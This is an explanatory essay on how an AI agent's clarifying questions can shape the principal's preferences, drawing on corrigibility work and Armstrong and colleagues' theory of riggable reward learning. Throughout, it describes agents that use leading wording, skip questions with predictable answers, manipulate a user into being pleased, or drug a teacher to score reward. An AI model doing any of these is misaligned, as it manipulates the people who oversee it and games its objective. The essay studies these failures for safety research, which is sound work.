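# Influencing principals' preferences while resolving ambiguous instructions

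## How resolving an ambiguous instruction can change what a person wants

People who give instructions to an AI agent rarely spell out everything they mean, so the agent has to settle the rest by guessing, asking a question, laying out options, or suggesting an interpretation. The purpose is usually to find out what the person wants, but people often haven't decided until someone asks, and the way they are asked can affect what they decide. An agent trying to learn a person's wishes may therefore change them, sometimes by accident and sometimes because its objective rewards it for doing so. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied this problem with formal models, experiments and thought experiments.

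Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a series of very short stories as thought experiments about a household agent called Cora and the man she works for, Prince. Prince tells her to "make the house look nice." Cora has a guess about what he means, but she can think of many other possibilities and doesn't trust herself to infer somebody's taste. She asks, and he says he wants her to tidy and clean. She keeps asking about the details until more questions would go against his earlier request not to bother him so much. Then she starts work, quietly narrating her thoughts, and begins with changes he can undo, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of an incinerator. In the next story, Prince turns up angry, holding a crumpled sheet of his notes that she had thrown out but not destroyed.

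Prince is Cora's *principal*. A principal is the person or group whose instructions an agent should follow and who may correct it. Cora is a *corrigible* agent, which means she helps her principal understand, correct and stop her, and doesn't resist or manipulate him. She is also a *corrigibility-only* agent, because she has no other aims. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building AI systems this way. In their example, a principal asks for maximum company profits, and the agent first seeks to clarify the timeframe, the limits on its methods, and whether it should flag harm to outsiders.

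### Guessing, asking, offering and proposing

Acting on a guess can be reasonable, because one action may be acceptable under every remaining reading of an instruction. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which evaluates how language models reason about incomplete preferences, relies on this observation. For example, emptying the bins is a good idea whether Prince wants the house cleaned, redecorated or ready for a photographer, so Cora can do it without interrupting him.

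Where the readings call for different actions, Cora can ask Prince a *clarifying question*. Answering takes some of his attention, and he has to put what he wants into words, which people find surprisingly hard. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared prompts that people wrote to describe their preferences with choices the same people made. As few as two choices predicted what they wanted as well as the prompts did, which Ellis and Huang attribute largely to the difficulty of translating preferences into prompts. Participants also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one. So Cora might learn more by showing Prince two pictures of living rooms than by asking him for a description, even if he would rather write one.

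Or she can make a *proposed interpretation*: "I take it you want the clutter gone and the furniture left where it is. Shall I start?" Prince only has to say yes, but this convenience gives Cora more influence over the answer. When she asks an open question, Prince supplies the answer himself. When she offers options, she chooses the list, and when she proposes an interpretation, she chooses the only candidate, which Prince can confirm with a distracted "fine".

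Three standard terms make the choice between these more precise. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each course of events a number for how good it is. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "ask first, then do whatever Prince answers." The *prior probability* of a reading is how likely the agent thinks it is before hearing any answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard model, in which there is one fixed reward function and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the agent is unsure which reward function is right, it can weight each by its probability.

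Suppose Cora's prior is 70% that Prince meant "tidy up" and 30% that he meant "redecorate". Tidying is worth 10 if he meant tidying and 4 if he meant redecorating. Repainting the walls is worth 10 if he meant redecorating and −20 if he meant tidying.

- Tidying at once has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.
- Repainting at once has an expected reward of 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11.
- Asking first, if the question costs 1 in annoyance, gives 10 − 1 = 9.

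Asking wins, but not by much. If the question cost 2, Cora would do better just to start tidying. (Her actual aim is to keep Prince able to correct her, not to score well on this sum, but any agent that has to choose between asking and acting faces something like it.)

The calculation assumes that Prince already means one thing or the other and that the question only reveals which. If the question could shift him from tidying to redecorating, the 70% would depend on whether and how Cora asks. An agent that could score well more easily by redecorating would then have a reason to ask in a way that led him to choose it. Theorists call a learning process *riggable* if the agent can shift the expected result through its choice of actions.

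### Revealing, forming and replacing a preference

An exchange may simply reveal a preference that was already there. Prince has always hated shoes in the hallway, and he tells Cora so when she asks about the hallway. She learns his preference without changing it.

If all preferences were like this, Cora's way of asking wouldn't matter much, because every competent method would produce the same answer. Decision theorists call this assumption procedure invariance, and it often fails. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of studies in which logically equivalent ways of asking led people to rank the same options differently. Slovic describes a view that people often construct their preferences as they answer. He even asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures give different orderings.

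Before Cora asked, Prince had never considered whether he wanted his books arranged by author or by colour. Decision theorists would call his preferences incomplete, because he neither preferred one arrangement nor rated them equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), some gaps in preferences have exactly one resolution, which the person can discover by reflection or by learning more. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing settles in advance which one the person will reach. Still others can't be resolved, typically because the options have advantages that the person can't put on one scale. If a moment's thought would always have led Prince to "by author", Cora's question revealed the preference he would have reached anyway. If he could have gone either way, the exchange helped him form a preference, and its details may well have decided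 which.

What people need in order to form a preference depends on the subject. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, borrow a classification from the economics of information. People can state some preferences as soon as they are asked (may Cora move the furniture?). For others they need to see examples (what colour should the walls be?) or get an explanation (oil or wax on the floorboards?). They tested this on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer directly, request examples or request a technical explanation. All 25 requested help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation.

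This is decent evidence that an agent that only asks bare questions will sometimes leave people stuck. It's much weaker evidence that the help was neutral. The percentages count any preference a participant wrote down, so they can't show whether different examples would have led the same person to a different sweater. The study's formal model can't show this either, because its user has a target item from the beginning and every preference that forms matches that item. The model covers only gaps with one right resolution, so an agent in it could fail to help the user but couldn't change which item they end up wanting.

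Suppose that Prince likes his living room full, with books in piles on the floor. Cora proposes clear surfaces and a bare floor. He's busy and agrees, and a week later he doesn't want the piles back. The exchange has replaced one preference with another. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), a philosophical introduction to the subject, would count the bookshelf as a case of preference change too, because adding a preference alters the person's preference ordering. But the two cases differ morally, because Prince already had a view about the piles that he could have defended, while he had no view about the order of the shelves for anyone to override.

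The cases look alike to Cora because each ends with Prince sincerely telling her what he wants. The risk is probably greatest where he most needs her help. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise psychological research in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They conclude that eliciting a preference also influences how it forms.

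### Giving information and changing values

Some changes in what people want seem harmless. Cora mentions that the paint Prince has picked will smell for a week, and he picks another. He wants a different paint only because he has learned a fact that bears on something he already cared about. Strohmaier and Messerli contrast this with fundamental preference change, in which a person's wants change without any new information about something they already wanted. They note that a strong tradition in economics and decision theory accepts only the first kind, treating tastes as fixed and any apparent change of taste as a change of belief.

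*A model of non-informational preference change* sets out an alternative to that tradition. It represents each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect the person's preferences at a given time. A change in which dimensions matter can change the preferences, even though the person has learned nothing new about the options. For example, Prince's living room could be more or less tidy, cosy or photogenic, but Prince has never cared how well it would photograph. Then Cora asks, "Should it look good in photographs?" She has told him nothing new about the room, but she may have added a dimension to the way he judges it, and so changed which possible living room he likes best.

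Theorists disagree about whether to model beliefs and preferences separately. Kanwal and Tran do, while allowing that each may affect the other. Carroll and colleagues use a single "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. In their model, Cora's remark about the smell of the paint can count as influence just as much as a campaign to turn Prince against clutter. The broad approach has some merit, since an agent can influence someone heavily with only true statements if it chooses which ones to make. But it makes the amount of influence a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong.

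### Influence the agent seeks and influence that just happens

It also matters why the change came about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent acted in order to bring the outcome about if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

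Suppose an agent could ask Prince a plain question but instead shows him pictures of bare rooms, and he comes to want one. To tell whether the agent showed him the pictures in order to change his taste, imagine that he would have come to want a bare room either way. If the plain question would then have suited the agent equally well, changing his taste was the purpose. If the agent would still have preferred the pictures, say because they get a clearer answer out of him, the change was a side effect. The agent may still have known that the pictures would change his taste, just as Bob knew that the car would burn. Ward and colleagues point out that the law has a separate notion, indirect intent, for side effects that are almost certain.

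Carroll and colleagues make a related distinction without mentioning intent. They measure influence against an *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's reward function would have evolved if the agent had done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes their reward function evolve differently from this baseline. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy for that objective influences the person. They describe an assistant whose user, Alice, asks it to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than keeping her to her plan. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which follows from the objective even though no programmer asked for it.

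An agent can have an influence incentive without intending the influence, in Ward and colleagues' sense. If seeing a clean house is bound to change Prince's taste, every policy that gets the house clean will influence him, even if the agent is indifferent to his taste.

### Why corrigibility makes the problem sharper

An agent with a fixed goal of its own, such as keeping dust below a certain level, has a target that conversation can't change. A corrigible agent takes its direction from the principal's preferences, which its own questions may have altered. If Cora's proposal talked Prince into bare floors, his approval of them is poor evidence that she understood what he meant by "nice". He may never correct her mistake, because he no longer sees one. A more corrigible agent also tends to face this problem more often, because Potham and Harms want theirs to seek guidance whenever a decision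 is ambiguous or irreversible, and each request could influence the principal's preferences.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the concept, partly addresses this. It requires a corrigible agent to tolerate and preferably assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, and not to attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It also warns that most goals one could give an agent would create incentives for manipulation and deception. What counts as manipulation is a hard question, but the word "attempt" limits the rule to influence that the agent seeks. The rule does not cover a question that the agent asks only to find out what Prince wants, even if the question happens to shift him from tidying to redecorating.

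An agent whose only goal is corrigibility has one less motive to steer its principal's preferences, so Cora has no taste in interiors to impose. But she still has to decide which pictures to show her principal, and that choice can change what he wants.

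## Learning a goal from answers the agent can steer

To give an AI system a learned goal, engineers usually fit a model of what people want and then train the system to score well according to that model. Cora can't separate these two stages, because she learns what Prince means while she works in his house, and much of her evidence comes from questions she chooses. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyze what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it.

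Stuart Armstrong had been writing about this for years. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), he looked for agent designs that would not manipulate the process that selects their values. *Proper value learning through indifference* warns that an agent might use "social manipulation and leading questioning", or just choose the order in which it processes evidence, to arrive at the values it prefers. The 2020 paper's definitions are precise enough to distinguish the learning processes that allow this from those that don't.

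### What counts as a learning process

In the model, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a *history*, h, and a reward function gives every history a score. An *environment*, μ, describes how the world responds by giving the probability of each observation for any record so far and any next action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior probability for each.

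A *learning process* is a conditional probability:

P(R | h)

This is the probability that R is the right reward function, given the history h. For Cora, the history would include the words she used, Prince's reply and whatever she did next. From that history, her learning process might assign a probability of 90% to "tidy" and 10% to "renovate".

The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value:

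V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

The formula scores each history the policy might produce by the reward functions that same history supports, then averages the results. All the trouble arises because the history appears twice after the second sum sign, as both the evidence for how to score the agent's conduct and the conduct to be scored.

The definition is so permissive that it even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it back. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong concedes that it might make more sense to reserve the word "learning" for better-behaved processes. He kept the broad usage because people call "ask your programmer" a way of learning, and an agent can easily rig it.

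The same post gives a simple example in which the agent's goal depends on which way up a tossed coin is. The agent can look at the coin, leave it alone, or set it to heads. If it looks, it becomes certain of its goal, with an even chance of either one. If it leaves the coin alone, it stays 50-50 between the two goals. If it sets the coin to heads, it has chosen its own goal. All three fit the definition of a learning process, so some further condition has to distinguish looking from setting.

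### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

This means that the world determines which reward function is right (or how likely each is to be right), and the history only provides evidence about which world the agent is in. The agent can investigate more or less thoroughly, but its actions don't change what there is to find. If no such rule exists, the process is *influenceable*.

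The other condition, unriggability, concerns averages. Reward functions are lists of scores, so one can average them: half of one plus half of another gives each history the mean of its two scores. Write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R for the average reward function that the agent holds after the complete history h. The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history h_m,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) · e(h) is the same for every policy π

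In words, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it plans to do next. If some plan would shift that average, the process is *riggable*. Looking at the coin satisfies the condition, but setting it to heads doesn't. The idea comes from a basic fact about evidence, which is that a person who expects an observation to make them more confident of something should already be more confident of it. An agent with an unriggable process can still decide how much to find out, but it can't push the expected result in a direction it likes.

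Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If the world determines which goal is correct, the average of the beliefs the agent might end up with equals its current belief, whatever it plans to do. But some unriggable processes can still be influenced, as the paper's main example shows.

### The child who asks a parent

A child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. He can ask only one parent and will treat the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives him 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives him 1, whichever parent he asks. There are four possible worlds, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. Armstrong and colleagues keep the learning process fixed and vary only what the child believes beforehand.

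If he knows that his parents agree and thinks BB and DD equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. The rule η assigns R_B to world BB and R_D to world DD, and he can learn which world he is in by asking either parent.

Now suppose the parents make up their minds independently, so that each of the four worlds has probability ¼. Whichever parent he asks, he has an even chance of hearing "banker", so his choice of parent doesn't make either career more likely and the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because no fact about the world settles his career. Consider BD, where his mother would say "banker" and his father "doctor". If he asks his mother and hears "banker", he becomes certain of R_B while still thinking BB and BD equally likely, so R_B would have to be right in BD with probability 1. If he asks his father and hears "doctor", he becomes certain of R_D while thinking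 DD and BD equally likely, so R_D would also have to be right in BD with probability 1. Both can't be true, so no rule η exists.

Finally, suppose he knows that the world is BD. He then chooses his career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable and he learns nothing from the answer. An agent that maximises its score will ask the mother and collect 10 instead of 1.

| What the child believes | Average reward function if he asks his mother | Average reward function if he asks his father | Kind of process |
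|---|---|---|---|
| His parents agree | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| His parents decide independently | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

The rule "do what the parent says" is the same in every row, so one can't tell from the rule alone whether an agent's way of learning is riggable. That also depends on what the agent can predict about the answers.

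### Paying to change the goal

Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. For example, the child who knows what each parent will say could face a penalty of 1 for asking his mother, whichever career turns out to be right.

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 higher in both columns, but the child's choice of parent also determines which column applies. If he asks his mother, his reward function becomes R_B and he gets 9. If he asks his father, it becomes R_D and he gets 1. So he asks his mother despite the penalty.

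A reader's comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* turns this into a case about asking permission. The designers have made asking a person whether to do something always score higher than just doing it. The agent is considering whether to give somebody heroin. If it gives the drug without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking scores 2 higher under either conclusion, but the agent gives the drug without asking because it expects 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking. The commenter found it strange that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its mind. The example is worrying for a corrigible agent because one of the more obvious safeguards, a bonus for consulting the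 principal, fails to make the agent ask.

An agent can also rig its learning process by not finding out the answer. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must learn whether people want cake or death, a stock example in this literature since the post *Cake, or death!*. The AI can ask two guards, one of whom always lies, and it accepts a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that he is the honest one. It is 98% sure of the red guard and expects him to say "cake". If death would be easier to provide, the AI does best to stop investigating at 98%, so that it never has to accept his answer.

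Armstrong and colleagues prove that the connection between rigging and waste is general. They say a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if, from some point on, another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the process could select. If the process is unriggable, the policy the agent rates best never sacrifices reward with certainty. This is because the average reward function is the same whatever the agent does, so a policy that is worse under every reward function is also worse under the average, and the agent has no reason to choose it.

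The companion theorem shows that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the same actions, answers and probabilities, but consistently replaces the reward functions that the answers point to, in a way that preserves averages. For example, a relabelling could subtract 1 from both of the child's reward functions whenever he asks his mother.

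The proof constructs a suitable relabelling for any riggable process. At some point in such a process, two actions lead to different average reward functions. The relabelling assigns new scores so that the second action always scores exactly 1 more than the first. Under the average reward function that the first action leads to, the first action scores 1 and the second scores 2. Under the average that the second action leads to, they score −1 and 0. The agent takes the first action because it would get 1 from the first and 0 from the second.

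So a riggable process doesn't necessarily cause visible waste with its current reward functions. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing under either reward function by asking his mother. The theorem is about how small a change would make him lose something by asking her.

The phrase "with certainty" matters because a perfectly honest learner can choose a policy that scores worse on average than another policy under each reward function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example with two reward functions, each equally likely to be right. Doing nothing scores 0 under both. Finding out which is right and pursuing it scores 1 under the right one and −2 under the other. Averaged over both possibilities, this policy scores −½ under each reward function, which is worse than doing nothing. But the −2 arises only under the reward function that turns out to be wrong, so the agent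 should still find out which is right and pursue it.

### Influence without rigging

In an unriggable learning process, the agent can't make one goal more likely, but it may still be able to influence which goal it gets in which situation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and its goal is for white to win; if the coin lands tails, it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the goals but not the sides. Each goal has probability ½ whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent should press it, because its goal will then be to lose, which is much easier than winning.

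*Rigged reward learning* gives a household example. A domestic robot has a switch for tidying or cooking, and its owner will be home in an hour to set it. The robot thinks the owner is equally likely to choose either. If it knew that cooking gave more reward, it could rig the process by setting the switch to "cook". It could also set the switch at random now, which isn't rigging because the odds are the same as if it had waited. The robot gains an extra hour of work, but the owner's opinion plays no part. An agent that has an incentive to avoid asking questions might do something similar with "make the house look nice", by choosing an interpretation at random, with odds that match its beliefs about what the user meant, and treating the question as settled.

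Unriggable processes are almost equivalent to uninfluenceable ones, even though they can behave this badly. The paper proves that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process in which the agent expects the same observations from the same actions and ends up with the same average reward function after every history. The agent's scores depend only on these expected observations and average reward functions, so the same policies are best in both processes. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments, but the set of all deterministic environments, in which every course of action has one definite result, is always enough. There are usually far more deterministic environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in assigning reward functions to environments.

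That freedom can produce some odd reward functions. For the child whose parents decide independently, suppose we keep all four worlds equally likely. The right reward function in each can then be:

- in BB, 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D
- in DD, 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B
- in BD and DB, 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D

These give the child scores of 14.5 in BB, −3.5 in DD and 5.5 in the other two. If his mother says "banker", he is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, the same value R_B gives. If she says "doctor", the average of −3.5 and 5.5 is 1, the same value R_D gives. The averages match, but nobody in the story wants success in banking to count one and a half times and success in medicine to count against him.

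Armstrong has also offered a more intuitive equivalent, in which a ghost has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are only two possible worlds, one for each decision the ghost might have made, and the child hears each answer with the same probability as before. Because the ghost's decision determines both parents' answers, the process is uninfluenceable without any strange reward functions.

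We can do the same for the chess player. Suppose the button doesn't change the goal but makes the coin land the other way up, which changes the side the agent plays. The goal is now a fact that the agent can't affect, and every observation is as likely as before. The best policy is still to press the button and lose on purpose. I think this makes the theorem somewhat less reassuring as a safety result. The theorem shows that an unriggable agent acts as if it were learning about some fact, but that fact may not be one that anybody meant it to learn.

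### Why better knowledge makes rigging possible

In 2021 Armstrong argued that a process that is unriggable but influenceable can become riggable when the agent learns more. The child with independent parents is unable to rig the process only because he thinks each parent is equally likely to say "banker". Suppose he finds his mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she favours banking. Asking her is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking his father is still worth 5.5. The process has become riggable, although neither the rule nor the parents have changed. If he had found the ghost's diary instead, his expectations about both parents would have changed together, and he still couldn't have rigged the process. So a process that stays unriggable whatever the agent learns is uninfluenceable. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, similarly described uninfluenceability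 as being unriggable in all background information about the universe.

So we can't rely on an agent to ask fair questions just because it doesn't know how people will react to unfair ones. When Cora first arrives, she may not know which wording will bring which answer from Prince. After a year of living with him she will, and the same learning process will then let her choose among goals by how she words her questions. Getting better at predicting him is also part of being useful to him.

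More freedom to communicate can have the same effect as more knowledge. Armstrong's example is a bot that looks after an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter its private sections. It checks this by asking for a password, and at first that request is the only message it can send. The bot therefore learns whether the user already knows the password. Then somebody lets it send any message. The best policy is now to tell every user the password, ask for it, and let them all in. The reward and the check are unchanged, and the bot still appears to be testing what users know, but it is now giving them the knowledge it tests for.

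### Cora's two wordings

A clarifying question can work like the forum bot's message when its wording carries part of the answer. Suppose that Cora's designers gave her the ordinary objective of scoring as well as possible by whatever Prince says he meant, instead of the aim of being corrigible. "Nice" could mean tidy or renovated. If Prince says "tidy", she can do an excellent job and score 10. If he says "renovate", the work is harder and she can score only 4. She is considering two ways to ask:

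- Wording 1: "Shall I get rid of all this mess for you?" Prince says "tidy" with probability 0.8.
- Wording 2: "Would you like the house tidied, or would you like me to renovate it?" Prince says "tidy" with probability 0.4.

Her expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 with wording 1 and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 with wording 2, so she picks wording 1, the leading one.

In the theory's terms, her average reward function is 0.8 tidy + 0.2 renovate after wording 1, and 0.4 tidy + 0.6 renovate after wording 2. The averages differ, so the process is riggable. She would use the leading wording even if it irritated Prince enough to lower her reward by 2 points whichever job he chose, since she would still expect 6.8 points from it. She never lies, and Prince may be sincere when he answers.

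The calculation doesn't include what Prince wanted before she spoke. If renovating were worth 10 and tidying 4, she would expect 5.2 from wording 1 and 7.6 from wording 2, so she would ask the even-handed question. An observer who saw only that version would think she was scrupulous. The formula also can't be used to identify which wording is fair. It shows only that the probability of each answer depends on the wording, and it would show this even if both wordings were slanted.

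### Treating an answer as evidence

One response is that Cora makes an elementary mistake by taking Prince's answer as final even though she knows it depends on how she asks. She should treat it as evidence about what he meant, and give it less weight when the question was leading.

Suppose Prince already has one job in mind, and Cora thinks there is a 40% chance that it is tidying. He always answers wording 2 truthfully. He answers wording 1 with "tidy" whenever he wants tidying, and also two times in three when he wants renovation. He will then say "tidy" with probability 0.4 after wording 2, and 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.8 after wording 1, just as before. But now, if he answers "tidy" to wording 1, her confidence that he wants tidying rises only from 40% to 50%, while "renovate" makes her certain that he wants renovation. Her average confidence in tidying after wording 1 is therefore 0.8 × 50%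 + 0.2 × 0% = 40%, the same as before she asked. The process is unriggable, and in fact uninfluenceable, because Cora is learning about a preference Prince had already settled on.

Her preference between the questions reverses as well. Suppose doing the wrong job scores 0. If the answer to wording 1 is "tidy", her best choice is to tidy, with an expected score of 5. If the answer is "renovate", her expected score is 4. Asking wording 1 therefore has an expected score of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, while wording 2 still has 6.4. Wording 1, the leading question, now has the lower expected score because it is less informative.

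Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach direct learning. They show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence what its user tells it is to make that information reveal more about the intended reward function. One assumption is that the user's answers affect the world only through what the agent then does, which wouldn't hold if saying "tidy" aloud led Prince to buy storage boxes.

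The best-known models of this kind are *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates it after every human action. The correct update depends on the human's whole policy, because the same action can indicate different goals when people behave differently. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to building AI assistants and argues that these games remove incentives for deception.

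In the discussion under *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Rohin Shah and Armstrong argued over whether an agent in such a game could rig its learning. Shah held that it couldn't, at least when it plays optimally. He argued that the game has one true reward function from the start, so the agent must update on evidence by the rules of probability, which rule out any plan that predictably pushes its beliefs one way. In his view, rigging requires an agent with two parts, a simple one that estimates what the human wants by a fixed rule and a more intelligent one that chooses actions and learns how to skew that estimate.

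Armstrong replied that the agent wouldn't think it was fooling anyone. It needs an assumption linking behaviour to preferences, for instance that people choose more or less rationally. Given that assumption, if the agent can predict that people who try heroin will ask for more, it will take the request as confirmation that they like heroin and see supplying it as an efficient way to satisfy them.

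Shah seems right about the mathematics, and Cora's case shows why. In the riggable version, she plans as if wording 1 makes "tidy" twice as likely, then interprets "tidy" as if the wording made no difference. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the probability that Prince had meant tidying all along would have to be both 0.8 and 0.4. But a version of Armstrong's point still holds. If Cora wrongly believes that Prince answers truthfully however she asks, she has no reason to choose the leading wording, but she may use it by accident and then confidently do the wrong job. Shah accepts that such an agent would learn the wrong preferences and act on them, and denies only that it would do so on purpose.

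How reassuring this is depends on where the assumption about Prince's answers comes from. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can't learn it from data within the model, because it never observes the right reward function and so has nothing to check the answers against. The designers have to supply the assumption. They would need to know how often Prince gives each answer for each thing he might mean and each way Cora might phrase the question. If Prince only forms a preference when she asks, there is no earlier preference for her to recover, and the theory has to be revised to allow for preferences that really change.

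### What an uninfluenceable process leaves open

Even a process that meets the stricter condition can produce an agent that few people would want in their home, because the agent still has a strong reason to gather information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. Similarly, Cora could treat every reading of "nice" fairly and still keep Prince up until three in the morning with questions.

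The process might also depend on the wrong fact. Armstrong has noted that "find out what the adult wants and do it" is uninfluenceable, but so are "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and asking an infant who answers at random, provided the infant's answer is already settled. Uninfluenceability requires only that the agent can't affect the fact, so the designers must make sure it is the right one.

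A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a more damaging objection. An agent could be certain, whatever happens, that its reward function is the amount its teacher smiles. Its learning process would be trivially unriggable, because it would have nothing left to learn, but it would have a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. The reader concluded that unriggability doesn't give the protection its name suggests, and that a better property would have to represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. Cora could do something similar if she were certain that "nice" meant "Prince is pleased when he looks at it". She could leave the house as it was and manipulate Prince into being pleased with it, because the theory protects her goal from her own influence but doesn't protect him.

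Preventing rigging also conflicts with corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent's behaviour affects what modifications they make. A corrigible agent has to allow such modifications. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify, but their main remedy is to tie the agent's goal to what the person would have said if the agent had behaved differently.

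## Learning from what the principal would have said without the agent

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy by imagining a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward function that was put in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because nothing it does now can change the paper. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write a reward function that is easy to maximise and put that in. The remedy is to have the agent maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it gains nothing, because the note isn't evidence of what would have been there without the agent.

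The first envelope would be little use to Cora, because an hour ago Prince hadn't thought about the house. The third can take account of things that haven't happened yet, such as Prince tripping over a shoe and deciding that he cares about the hallway, and it leaves out only Cora's part in them. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) attributes an earlier version of the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his version, designers hide the AI's goal in an envelope it can't open, so it has to reason about what it would find inside.

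### Fixing a default policy

The construction works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, π₀, which the agent doesn't have to follow, and define

η(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

For each possible environment μ, η gives the probability that R is the right reward function. It is the average of the probabilities that the original learning process would assign to R after each history the default policy π₀ might have produced in μ, weighted by how likely each history is. Because the designers fix π₀ in advance, η depends only on the environment, which is all that uninfluenceability requires. The agent's actual actions still give it evidence, but only about which environment it is in, and therefore about what would have been learned under the default policy.

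If the default policy for the child choosing between banking and medicine is to ask his mother, the right career is the one she would name. He can still ask his father, but his father's answer is now only a clue to what his mother would say.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-3 grid. A robot starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The robot asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. Until it asks, it gives the two reward functions equal weight.

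Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each set-up. The default policy was to walk three squares east, which leads to the mother and then into a wall. The counterfactual agent's goal was therefore whatever the mother would say, and they also treated her answer as the correct goal when they scored the standard agent.

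In one set-up, both agents know that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The standard agent's goal becomes banking only after its mother says "banker", so it walks to her and back to ask a question whose answer it already knows, and scores 9.5. Going straight to the money would have been better under either reward function.

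The standard agent does worse when both parents will say "doctor". The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The standard agent does not ask. While it remains evenly split between the two goals, it counts the money as half of 10 and estimates its own score at 4.9, whereas asking would commit it to a goal worth less than 1. By the mother's standard, it scores −0.1. It avoids the question because it has correctly predicted the answer, which suggests that an agent may not ask more as it comes to know its principal better.

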